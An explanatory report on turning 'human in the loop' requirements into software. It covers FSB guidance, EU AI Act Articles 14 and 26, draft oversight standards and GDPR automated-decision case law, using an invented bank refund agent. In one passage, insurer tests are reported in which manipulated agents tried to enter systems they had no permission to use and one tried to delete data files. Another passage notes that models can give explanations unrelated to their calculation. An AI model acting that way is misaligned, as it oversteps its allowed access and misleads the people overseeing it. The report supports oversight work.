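# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI: from regulation and risk committees to technical specifications

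## What human in the loop means, and who has to act on it

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people understand, watch, correct or stop an AI system. "Human in the loop" is one such arrangement, in which a person must approve a decision or action before it takes effect. Lawmakers, financial supervisors and company boards now ask for human oversight, usually in a sentence or two, and other people then have to implement the request in software.

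Suppose a bank's risk committee (the board or executive body that decides which risks the bank accepts and under what controls) writes that "a human must be in the loop for material customer payments". An engineer cannot build from this sentence. Software needs an amount or a list in place of "material", and the sentence doesn't settle whether a payment of 400 euros is material, whether ten payments of 40 euros to the same customer are, or whether a refund counts as a payment or as the correction of an earlier one. "A human" could be anyone with a login. "In the loop" could mean that the money waits for the person or that the person reads about it afterwards. One engineer might hold every payment above some amount until a case handler clicks a button, while another might let all the payments go and mail a supervisor a list at six o'clock, and both could tell the committee in good faith that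 a human is in the loop.

### Agents, tool calls and an invented bank

Much of the AI that banks have used for years produces a score or a prediction, which a person or another program then acts on. An AI agent can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal by using software tools. Each request it makes to another system, such as to send a payment or delete a file, is a tool call.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the policies of national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The agent may also connect to databases, payment systems and other agents. Errors in the model reach these other systems through tool calls. DIGIT's *12 Steps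 to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) mentions a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A program outside the model can hold a tool call before it runs, which makes the call a convenient point at which to involve a person.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer complains that the bank charged a fee twice, or that a transfer went to the wrong account. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the customer's transactions, decides whether the bank owes a refund and how much, pays it, and writes to the customer. It proposes 2,000 refunds a day. Only the payment moves money, though the letter might promise some. The committee's sentence about material customer payments applies to this agent, but nobody at the bank can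 yet tell which of the 2,000 refunds it covers.

### Six forms of oversight

The Board lists six common forms of human oversight in its June draft and adds that there may be others. The six forms differ mainly in when the person acts.

Human in command comes earliest, when people decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits. They also manage its overall impact, but they don't handle single cases. The Board is thinking of highly autonomous systems here, including agents. At the refund bank, the group in command would decide, before release and at each review, which kinds of complaint the agent may settle and which accounts it may pay into.

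With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision the AI makes. The Board thinks this may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Staff at the refund bank would open all 2,000 proposals each day, and no money would move until a staff member had accepted the proposal.

A human on the loop lets the system act by itself and steps in periodically, or only when needed, such as when a confidence score is low or a decision needs to be overridden. The Board describes a chatbot that answers routine questions alone and alerts staff when it detects frustration in the customer's messages. The refund agent would issue payments by itself, while a person monitored them and interrupted any that looked unusual.

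"AI in the loop" is a confusing name for using a second AI system to help people oversee the first. The second system monitors the first and raises alerts, and people respond to them. The Board expects that firms may need this as they use AI for more tasks. For refunds, a separate model might compare each payment with the complaint behind it and pass any mismatches to a complaints handler. What the handler sees then depends on how well that model detects mismatches.

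A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict the system once something has gone wrong. The Board describes a range of options, from complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover from automatic to human operation. If someone only cuts the refund agent's power, a customer may be left with a letter promising money that the agent has not yet sent. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and someone can account for the half-finished work.

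Contestability comes last, after the decision. The person affected appeals, and the firm has to provide a way to review and redress the outcome. The Board gives the example of a customer who suspects bias in a loan refusal. Appeals could correct the refund agent's wrongful refusals but not its overpayments, because a customer who received 900 euros too much probably won't write in.

A firm can use several of these forms at once, and the Board expects it to define when a system moves from one to another. The refund bank could have people in command of the limits, in the loop for large refunds and on the loop for small ones, as well as a kill switch and an appeal route. Read strictly, the Board's definition of human in the loop requires a person to approve *all* decisions, so an agent that pays small refunds on its own would not qualify, and the committee's sentence about material payments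 would not describe a human in the loop. The Board covers that arrangement under a different heading, where it suggests human approval at checkpoints for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value. It is easier to apply the term to each action than to the whole system.

Even then somebody has to settle what counts as a decision. An insurance claim ends in one yes or no, but the refund agent makes several choices before a payment: which transactions to look at, whether the bank was at fault, and how much it owes. A reviewer who approves only the final payment may miss an error about whether the bank was at fault, because the payment can still look reasonable. Requiring approval for every tool call is possible, but the reviewer would spend most of the day on account lookups, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. The Board considers it impractical for people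 to monitor agents' decisions in real time as use grows, and its glossary defines agentic AI partly by "limited human oversight".

### One phrase for all six

In ordinary use, "human in the loop" covers most of this list and some things outside it. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that some people use the phrase for supervision while developers train a model and others for supervision once customers are using it. They also call human in the loop a legal requirement under Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. But the wording they quote from the article is that people "can oversee" how a system functions, which is broader than approving each decision.

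Dinstein and Kim's more useful complaint is that people ask for a human without specifying whether they want someone who knows the business process, someone who knows where the AI tool tends to fail, or someone with the authority to overrule it. For a customer service chatbot that handles refunds, they would choose experienced service representatives with the power to intervene. For a tool that screens job applications, they would choose recruiters. They would leave some loops without a person altogether. A chatbot that helps customers find a form, they argue, needs only an occasional check, and constant human intervention would cancel the benefit. They rely on examples and offer no measurements, but the examples do show why the bank cannot fill the post until it knows what the post is for. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, similarly objects that current AI rules call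 for someone with competence, training and authority, but "Nobody says who exactly the person is."

Some regulators have doubts about the phrase for another reason. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. They have a point, because a firm can put a person in front of every payment and still have nobody who answers for the result. But accountability needs specifying too. Someone has to be able to trace a wrong refund back to the people who allowed it, and there may be quite a few of them.

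### Who hands what to whom

A human-in-the-loop requirement usually passes through eight parties before it is implemented as a screen with two buttons. In a small firm, one person may fill several of these roles.

| Who | What they hand on |
|---|---|
| Legislator | A duty in general words: people must be able to oversee certain AI systems. |
| Supervisor | An account of what firms should do to meet the duty, with examples of good and poor practice. |
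| Standards body | Technical requirements that a firm can check a system against. |
| Board risk committee | The bank's risk appetite, and an instruction about which kinds of action need a person. |
| Independent risk function | An assessment of this particular agent, with the controls it must have before release. |
| Product owner | Exact rules for the product: which refunds wait, for whom and for how long. |
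| Engineer | Software that holds the refund, shows the case to a person and records the answer. |
| Reviewer | A decision on the refund, with a reason, which goes back up the chain as evidence. |

The order is less neat in practice, because supervisors and standards bodies work at the same time and a bank may hear from one long before the other. The duties at the top can also fall on two companies, because the EU AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If the refund bank buys its agent, some of the engineers in the table work for the vendor, and the bank can add only the approval steps that the vendor's design allows. The FSB therefore suggests that firms ask before buying how far a system's design makes meaningful oversight possible.

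International bodies such as the FSB are slightly outside the chain but influence it. Their guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), judged the FSB's practices likely to influence supervisors, who deal with banks directly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, a set of good and poor examples drawn partly from its supervisory work.

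Guidance from that level is still general. In its final guidance, also from October, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger is a machine-checkable rule that decides when an action must wait for a person. Each firm has to write its own. That is reasonable, since no global body could know what a large refund is at a particular bank, but it means that nobody above the risk committee will define "material".

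The bank divides this work among three "lines of defence". The first line is the business itself, including the product owner, who assesses the agent's risks and runs its controls. The second line is the independent risk function, which monitors AI risks across the whole bank and can challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two. The board and senior management set the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the bank has formally accepted. The FSB suggests that they might also prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

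The handover from the committee and the risk function to the product owner needs the most care. Until then, people can work with a word like "material" because other people read it and use their judgement, but afterwards every term has to become something a program can evaluate. If the word arrives undefined, the product owner or the engineer will define it, because the software won't run otherwise. An engineer who types 500 into a settings file to get a test to pass has decided how much unreviewed risk the bank takes, and the committee may never hear of it.

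The reviewer comes last and has the least influence over the design. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and the reviewer can supply very little of that alone. The engineer decides what appears on the screen, the product owner decides how many cases arrive in an hour, and a manager decides whether rejecting a refund counts for or against the reviewer. The reviewer is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

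Records can link these people to an agent's action after the fact. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase suggested that firms may need to see which person, software service or other agent "invoked, approved, configured, or supervised" an agent. At the refund bank, these would probably be four different parties: the complaints system that started the agent on a case, the risk function that cleared it for use, the engineer who set its limits, and the complaints handler who was watching it at the time. If the log named only the handler, a wrong refund would look like one person's mistake.

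## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the standards meant to make it concrete

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about a page long and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". It requires providers of some AI systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them, but leaves most decisions about how to do this to the providers and their customers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the law as of 27 July 2026, after an amendment postponed the article without changing its wording.

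### Which systems, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I of the Act lists the laws), or because it serves one of the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product. Its other examples include exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring that can prevent somebody from getting a loan.

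The invented bank's refund agent resembles none of these. It works out whether the bank owes a customer money, not whether the customer is creditworthy, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it. Article 14 would cover the same bank's loan-scoring model. The refund agent's classification can change without anyone noticing, though. If the product owner later allowed it to raise a customer's overdraft limit as a gesture of goodwill, it might be assessing creditworthiness. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, and that a firm needs an approved note explaining why a system is or isn't high-risk.

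The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help with borderline cases, but they cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, which would be more useful to engineers. It had announced but not yet published these when it released the classification draft for comment in May.

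Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but earlier that year the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. An older system that helps a city council decide on benefits could therefore run for years before it has to comply.

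### What the provider has to design for

Paragraph 1 requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The Act doesn't define "effectively". Oversight has to be possible during use, so a committee's approval before release isn't enough. The requirement also covers design, so a provider can't ship a system that nobody can follow and rely on the customer's staff to make up for it.

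Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The paragraph does not cover a bank's own losses. If the refund agent pays someone 900 euros too much, the bank loses money but no fundamental right is harmed, whereas a loan model that rejects one ethnic group more often than another does the kind of harm the paragraph is about. Holding every payment above a certain amount is a sensible way to limit losses, but it would not prevent discrimination in small loans. A risk committee that wants one rule to satisfy both the law and its own risk appetite should check that the rule catches both kinds of harm.

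Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the provider of a loan-scoring model might build in an override function and write in the instructions that a credit officer should read the file of every applicant who falls just below the cut-off.

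The provider has to identify both types before the system goes on the market. At that point, it knows the model's weaknesses but usually not how many loan applications a particular bank receives on a Monday. The bank knows its own workload but has to rely on what the provider tells it about the weaknesses. Article 14 provides no way to combine this knowledge except through the documents that come with the system, so a buyer would do well to ask what workload the provider assumed.

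### Five abilities, and what each leaves to the engineer

Paragraph 4 comes closest to a specification. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Because this requires only that they be able to act, a system with an override button that nobody has pressed in a year could satisfy paragraph 4, although it would be hard to argue that such oversight was effective in the sense of paragraph 1.

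Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has tried to turn the article into practical measures in a non-binding guide. The guide came out of a pilot project in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph with two invented cases, a system that proposes how much social aid a family should receive and a smart insulin pump that proposes doses for patients with a chronic illness. Both cases help show where general guidance stops and engineers have to work out the details themselves.

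**(a) Understanding and monitoring.** The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. For the aid system, AESIA wants officials to see, in ordinary language, how accurately the system predicts which families will fall into social exclusion and how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics. An engineer can build both displays, but the accuracy figure will be months out of date because nobody knows at the time of the decision which families will end up excluded. Consistency can be measured immediately if somebody has defined "similar". The engineer still has to choose how many cases to use when calculating each number, how far it may drop before the system raises an alert, and who receives the alert.

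**(b) Automation bias.** Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when a system gives people information or recommendations for a decision. Awareness can't be built into software, and AESIA instead proposes training and a test mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to see whether people notice. These measures don't cover the design of the ordinary working screen, which may matter more. An official who reads the proposed amount before opening the family's file may judge the case differently from one who has to enter a figure first. The engineer also decides whether "accept" is already selected, and whether a rejection requires a written reason when an acceptance takes one click. Article 14 doesn't address any of these choices, and a provider could meet the letter of (b) with a paragraph in the manual.

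**(c) Interpreting the output.** The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. AESIA suggests that explanations move from the general picture to the detail, suit the reader's level, and use counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. The aid system should be able to show a refused family why it was refused and under what conditions it would have been accepted. This advice is a decent starting point for designing the explanation screen, but it doesn't settle how to check that an explanation is true. A model can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with its calculation, so an interpretation tool can lead an official who trusts it to misread the output. The engineer needs some test of whether the result changes when the stated condition changes.

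**(d) Setting the output aside.** The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Programmers would build these as separate functions. Disregarding an aid proposal means leaving it unused, overriding it means substituting another amount, and reversing it means undoing a decision that has already taken effect. Reversal is the most difficult. The council can correct next month's payment, but a family that received too much may have spent the money. Insulin stays in the body, so the doctor's power to intervene is useful only before the pump delivers a dose. For each kind of output, somebody has to establish how long it can be undone and which other systems have already received it. AESIA usefully adds that the system should record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the person finally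 took. A manager can later use these records to work out how often people changed anything.

**(e) Stopping the system.** The overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. AESIA asks for immediate deactivation, backed by a business continuity plan so that the underlying work can recover. The pump is harder to stop safely because a patient with diabetes still needs insulin afterward. The safe state might be a fixed low dose, the last dose a doctor approved, or an alarm and a return to manual injection, and a doctor would have to help choose. The engineer also needs to know whether the button should stop one pump or many. If one pump malfunctions after a software update, the right response may be to halt every pump with that update, but the patient who presses stop shouldn't have the power to do that.

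### How far the Spanish guide gets

Article 14 leaves open whether high-risk uses should have a human in the loop. AESIA recommends one, even where the volume of actions is high, and assigns that arrangement to both of its cases. It defines a human on the loop, more narrowly than the FSB does, as a person who checks actions after the system has carried them out. It does not particularly recommend this arrangement, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo.

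The recommendation suits the aid system, which only makes proposals, because applications don't need to be handled within seconds and an official can review them one by one. It is harder to apply to the pump. In AESIA's description, the system proposes the next dose, the doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood values, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount and administers it. This procedure is clear, but it gives up much of the benefit of a smart pump. A pump that adjusted its dose through the night would need a doctor awake to approve each change. AESIA doesn't specify how long a proposal may wait, how many patients a doctor may oversee, or what the pump should do if the doctor doesn't answer. Elsewhere in the guide, it acknowledges that human intervention in every action is often impossible at high volume, but it doesn't say what a provider should do when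 this conflicts with its recommendation.

The recommendation also does not follow from the law. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to risk and autonomy, and a provider could argue that continuous monitoring, alarms and a good stop function are proportionate for a pump. A regulator might not accept that argument, and the Spanish guide suggests some reluctance to do so in Spain.

The guide is strongest on who does what. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy, and the provider supplies the technical means for it. Staff training should get special attention whenever new data or a new version of the model goes into the system. The guide also lists 32 documents for providers and deployers to write, but 24 of them cover other requirements of the Act, such as those on data, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Only four deal with the level of autonomy and the means of interrupting the system.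 A team could therefore write most of the documents without deciding which actions need a person's approval.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is much more specific and covers remote biometric identification, in which a system tries to identify someone without their participation, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

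This is the only place where Article 14 requires approval before an action takes effect, so it is the only place where the article requires a human in the loop as engineers use the term. The rule is specific enough to build. An identification starts the wait, two people must confirm it, and the wording implies that a disagreement blocks action, because one confirmation is not enough. However, the requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those areas can do a great deal of damage.

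Even this rule leaves the engineer to decide what "separately" means. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the log will contain two approvals, but the second may not be fully independent. Software can easily hide the first answer. It is harder to prevent two people at neighbouring desks from talking, or to decide what a reviewer should see besides the two photographs. The system's confidence score would be informative, but it would also push both reviewers in the same direction.

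### The deployer's people

Article 14 addresses the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the obligations of deployers, requires them in its second paragraph to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty takes effect on the same dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

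Firms know how to document competence and training, but authority is harder. A credit officer may have an override button, and so formal authority, but also a team leader who asks at the end of each week why the override rate has gone up. "Support" could mean a lawyer to call, a colleague to take over the queue, or enough time to read the file, and the Act doesn't specify which. The IAPP article reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the person named understands the model, was on duty when the decision came up, or was free to say no.

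The article lets deployers organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so a bank can decide how many credit officers to employ. But deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

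Where EU financial services law already regulates a firm's internal governance, as it does for banks, complying with those rules also satisfies the monitoring duty, and the firm keeps the logs as part of its records under financial law. The firm must still assign competent people and be able to name them.

### What a harmonised standard would add

Articles 14 and 26 don't set a catch rate, a minimum review time or a number of cases per reviewer. They also don't define an action, so it is unclear whether an agent that looks up an account, drafts a letter and sends a payment has taken one action or three. Some of this lack of detail is reasonable in a law that covers both exam scoring and surgery. EU product law generally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these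 standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications and lists human oversight among their subjects.

Once a harmonised standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider can comply in some other way, but it then has to make its own case that, for example, its stop function leads to a safe state. Most companies will probably want the presumption, which gives a committee of technical experts considerable influence over what "effectively" comes to mean.

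The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that run a joint committee on AI. According to a research note in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) series, updated on 21 October 2026, the two bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, and the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By that update, one harmonised standard had been published, on the quality management systems of AI providers. Standards on other topics, including human oversight, were still in development.

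To speed things up, the two bodies decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and others comment, and then a formal vote. The two bodies also allowed the vote to be skipped if the enquiry is positive. In that case, the committee will deal with the comments in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The target was the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the fast track could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU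 standards for AI* (2026).

The critics worry about the standard's content as well as the procedure. For example, an expert might comment during the enquiry that the requirements on automation bias are not detailed enough to test against. Under the shortcut, the standard could still be published with those requirements unchanged, and providers could rely on it for the presumption of conformity until a second version appeared.

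### From Part 1 to Part 3

Human oversight has moved from Part 1 to Part 3 of the prEN 18229 series, where "pr" marks a draft. Part 1 used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, which is why it is the part named in AESIA's guide and in VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by the German association of electrical engineers. The committee then split up the subjects. In March, the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), still described Part 3 as covering transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging, and by August Part 3 covered only human oversight.

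An engineer who builds an approval step will probably need both parts. Part 3 covers human intervention, while the draft of Part 1 covers the events a system should log to help the deployer monitor it. For remote biometric identification, Part 1 also has a clause on recording who was involved in the review.

Part 3 (prEN 18229-3) went to public enquiry in the summer. The German standards body's version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. No result of the enquiry seems to be public yet. The scope statement in the British standards body's version, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for human oversight in any sector. It gives the main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that only uses a bought system is not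 part of that main audience, and the standard is unlikely to specify how many credit officers the bank needs.

The draft costs at least 105.20 euros, but DIN publishes the table of contents, and the headings are more practical than anything in Article 14. One clause covers the reaction timeframe, which suggests that providers will have to consider how quickly a person must act for the intervention to help. Since the draft covers every sector, it is unlikely to give a number of seconds, and providers will probably have to work out their own. Other clauses deal with overload and conflict, with reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state each have their own clause, as a programmer would want. The draft also has a clause on limits to the residual risk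 for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, which might stop providers from handing all the difficult problems to their customers.

Some clauses on biometric identification cover technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other, so the committee is at least aware of the problem with the word "separately".

Automation bias gets two clauses, one on awareness and one on testing, which together take up less than a page. A requirement to test would still go further than Article 14, which asks only for awareness, but that length leaves little room to specify how many errors a tester should plant or what share of them people should catch.

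The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It does not name approval before an action as a category, so outside the biometric clauses, a provider whose main safeguard is an approval step may have to work out where it belongs. The standards committee seems to have thought mostly of people who watch a system and correct it. This is consistent with Article 14 but quite different from what many risk committees mean by a human in the loop.

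ISO/IEC is developing a second, international document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42105. It reached the draft ballot stage in November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. It extends an earlier ISO/IEC specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Because it offers guidance, a firm would have little to certify against, and following it would give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard. It may still be the more convenient text for a company outside Europe, or for a system that isn't high-risk, like the refund agent.

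### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Article 14 doesn't mention AI agents, and researchers disagree about how well it suits them. *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI Agents Under EU Law* find a mismatch, while *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* finds a natural fit between the article and a system in which people approve individual actions and software logs the approvals.

Some of Article 14's wording supports the first view. It refers to an "output" that a person interprets and may then override, which describes a loan score well, because the credit officer sees the score and decides before anything happens. An agent may have changed a customer's address, cancelled a card and sent a letter before anybody looks, and its "output" is a set of changes in several databases. The requirement that the provider identify the oversight measures before sale is also awkward for agents. A deployer can connect an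 agent to a new payment system months later, and the provider can't have worked out when a person should stop a payment in a system it never saw. The oversight duty and the risk classification also both depend on the system's "intended purpose", which a loan model has but a general office agent lacks, because it does whatever the staff ask of it that day.

An agent acts through tool calls, which a separate program can hold before they run. Run-time policies, rules the program checks as the agent works, can determine which calls wait for a reviewer, and the log shows who approved what. Rejecting a payment at this point overrides the output before it takes effect, so nobody has to reverse it. Blocking all further calls achieves much of what a stop button should do, although somebody still has to deal with the half-finished work.

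Much of the disagreement is about what people should oversee. Approving individual calls serves abilities (d) and (e) well, because these are about intervening, but it does less for (a) and (c), which are about understanding. A reviewer who approves a refund of 40 euros may understand that call perfectly and still not know that it is the tenth refund to the same customer this week. An agent can also do harm through a series of calls that are each unobjectionable, such as looking up an address, changing it and ordering a new card, and a reviewer would have to see the series to object to it. Showing the reviewer the earlier calls helps much less when there are three hundred of them than when there are five.

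How well logged approval fits Article 14 depends on the agent. For an agent with a narrow job and a few consequential tools, logged approval together with some view of the whole case could plausibly give reviewers all five abilities. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps across many systems, approval of single actions would either overwhelm reviewers or cover only a small part of what the agent does. The provider would then have to rely more on monitoring, or on anticipatory oversight, in which people examine and limit what the agent may do before it starts. Article 14 permits all of these because it requires only that measures be proportionate to the agent's risk and autonomy. It gives no method for determining what is proportionate, so a provider and a regulator could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

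## When a human's part in a decision about a person counts in law

Article 14 is about how providers design systems. Data protection law also has rules that depend on what a person actually did in a particular decision. If nobody took a real part in a decision with serious effects on someone, extra duties and rights apply. A reviewer who only clicks "confirm" doesn't change that, though a proper review can mean that they no longer apply. These rules don't depend on the AI Act's risk classes, so they may apply when the refund agent refuses somebody a refund, even though Article 14 probably doesn't cover that agent.

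LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law, distinguishes two roles that human review can play. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and data protection law can also require a firm to provide review. Firms easily confuse the two roles because the same employee might perform both.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met.

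There must first be a decision, a word the Court reads broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a credit score. The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or economic situation. Finally, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, but the regulation sets no minimum amount of money. Refusing to return 900 euros to a customer who needs it for the rent might have such an effect, while refusing to return a 12-euro fee probably does not.

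If all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision in principle, and the person affected doesn't have to object first. The decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

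A human can therefore take part before or after the decision. An employee who examines a proposed refusal before it goes out may prevent the decision from being solely automated. If an exception allowed an automated refusal, a colleague who reconsiders it at the customer's request provides the safeguard, but this review doesn't turn the original refusal into a human decision.

Putting an employee at the end of the process isn't enough by itself for a firm to escape Article 22. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from European data protection regulators, under which a firm can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and its oversight of the decision has to be more than "a token gesture". An engineer can't tell from either phrase how much involvement is enough, and two court cases have since dealt with parts of that question.

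### A credit score that was already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It maintained that the lenders made the actual decisions.

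According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee had made the final refusal. Article 22 could therefore have applied to neither the agency, which had only calculated a number, nor the bank, which had a human in the process.

The Court of Justice disagreed. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score plays a determining role, and producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

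According to a Dutch government letter on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the ruling applies even when a human takes the final decision. That is a fair reading of the result, but the Court did not examine what the bank employee had done. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it took the facts about the lender's reliance on scores from the German court, so it didn't have to decide whether an employee who studied each file and still agreed with nearly every score would have changed the outcome. It also didn't set a percentage for "almost all".

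### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the human's part in a case where Uber had permanently closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software produced the first signal, but Uber said a risk team in Kraków had then investigated every case by hand.

In 2021 the first court accepted Uber's account because the drivers hadn't contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). The appeal court instead found that the decisions were solely automated. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes its conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or given them a hearing. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which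 the risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide.

The Kraków team may have been thorough, but the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same practice largely because of what each side had contested or shown. A bank's claim that its staff check every case is therefore weak evidence without records of particular cases. The GDPR likewise requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they follow its basic principles.

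Later enforcement against Uber concerned decisions with no human reviewer. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which had received the original complaint. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the fine came to about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed. Because these decisions had no reviewer, a bank that has one can't learn from the fine how good its review must be.

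### Whether Article 22 has changed

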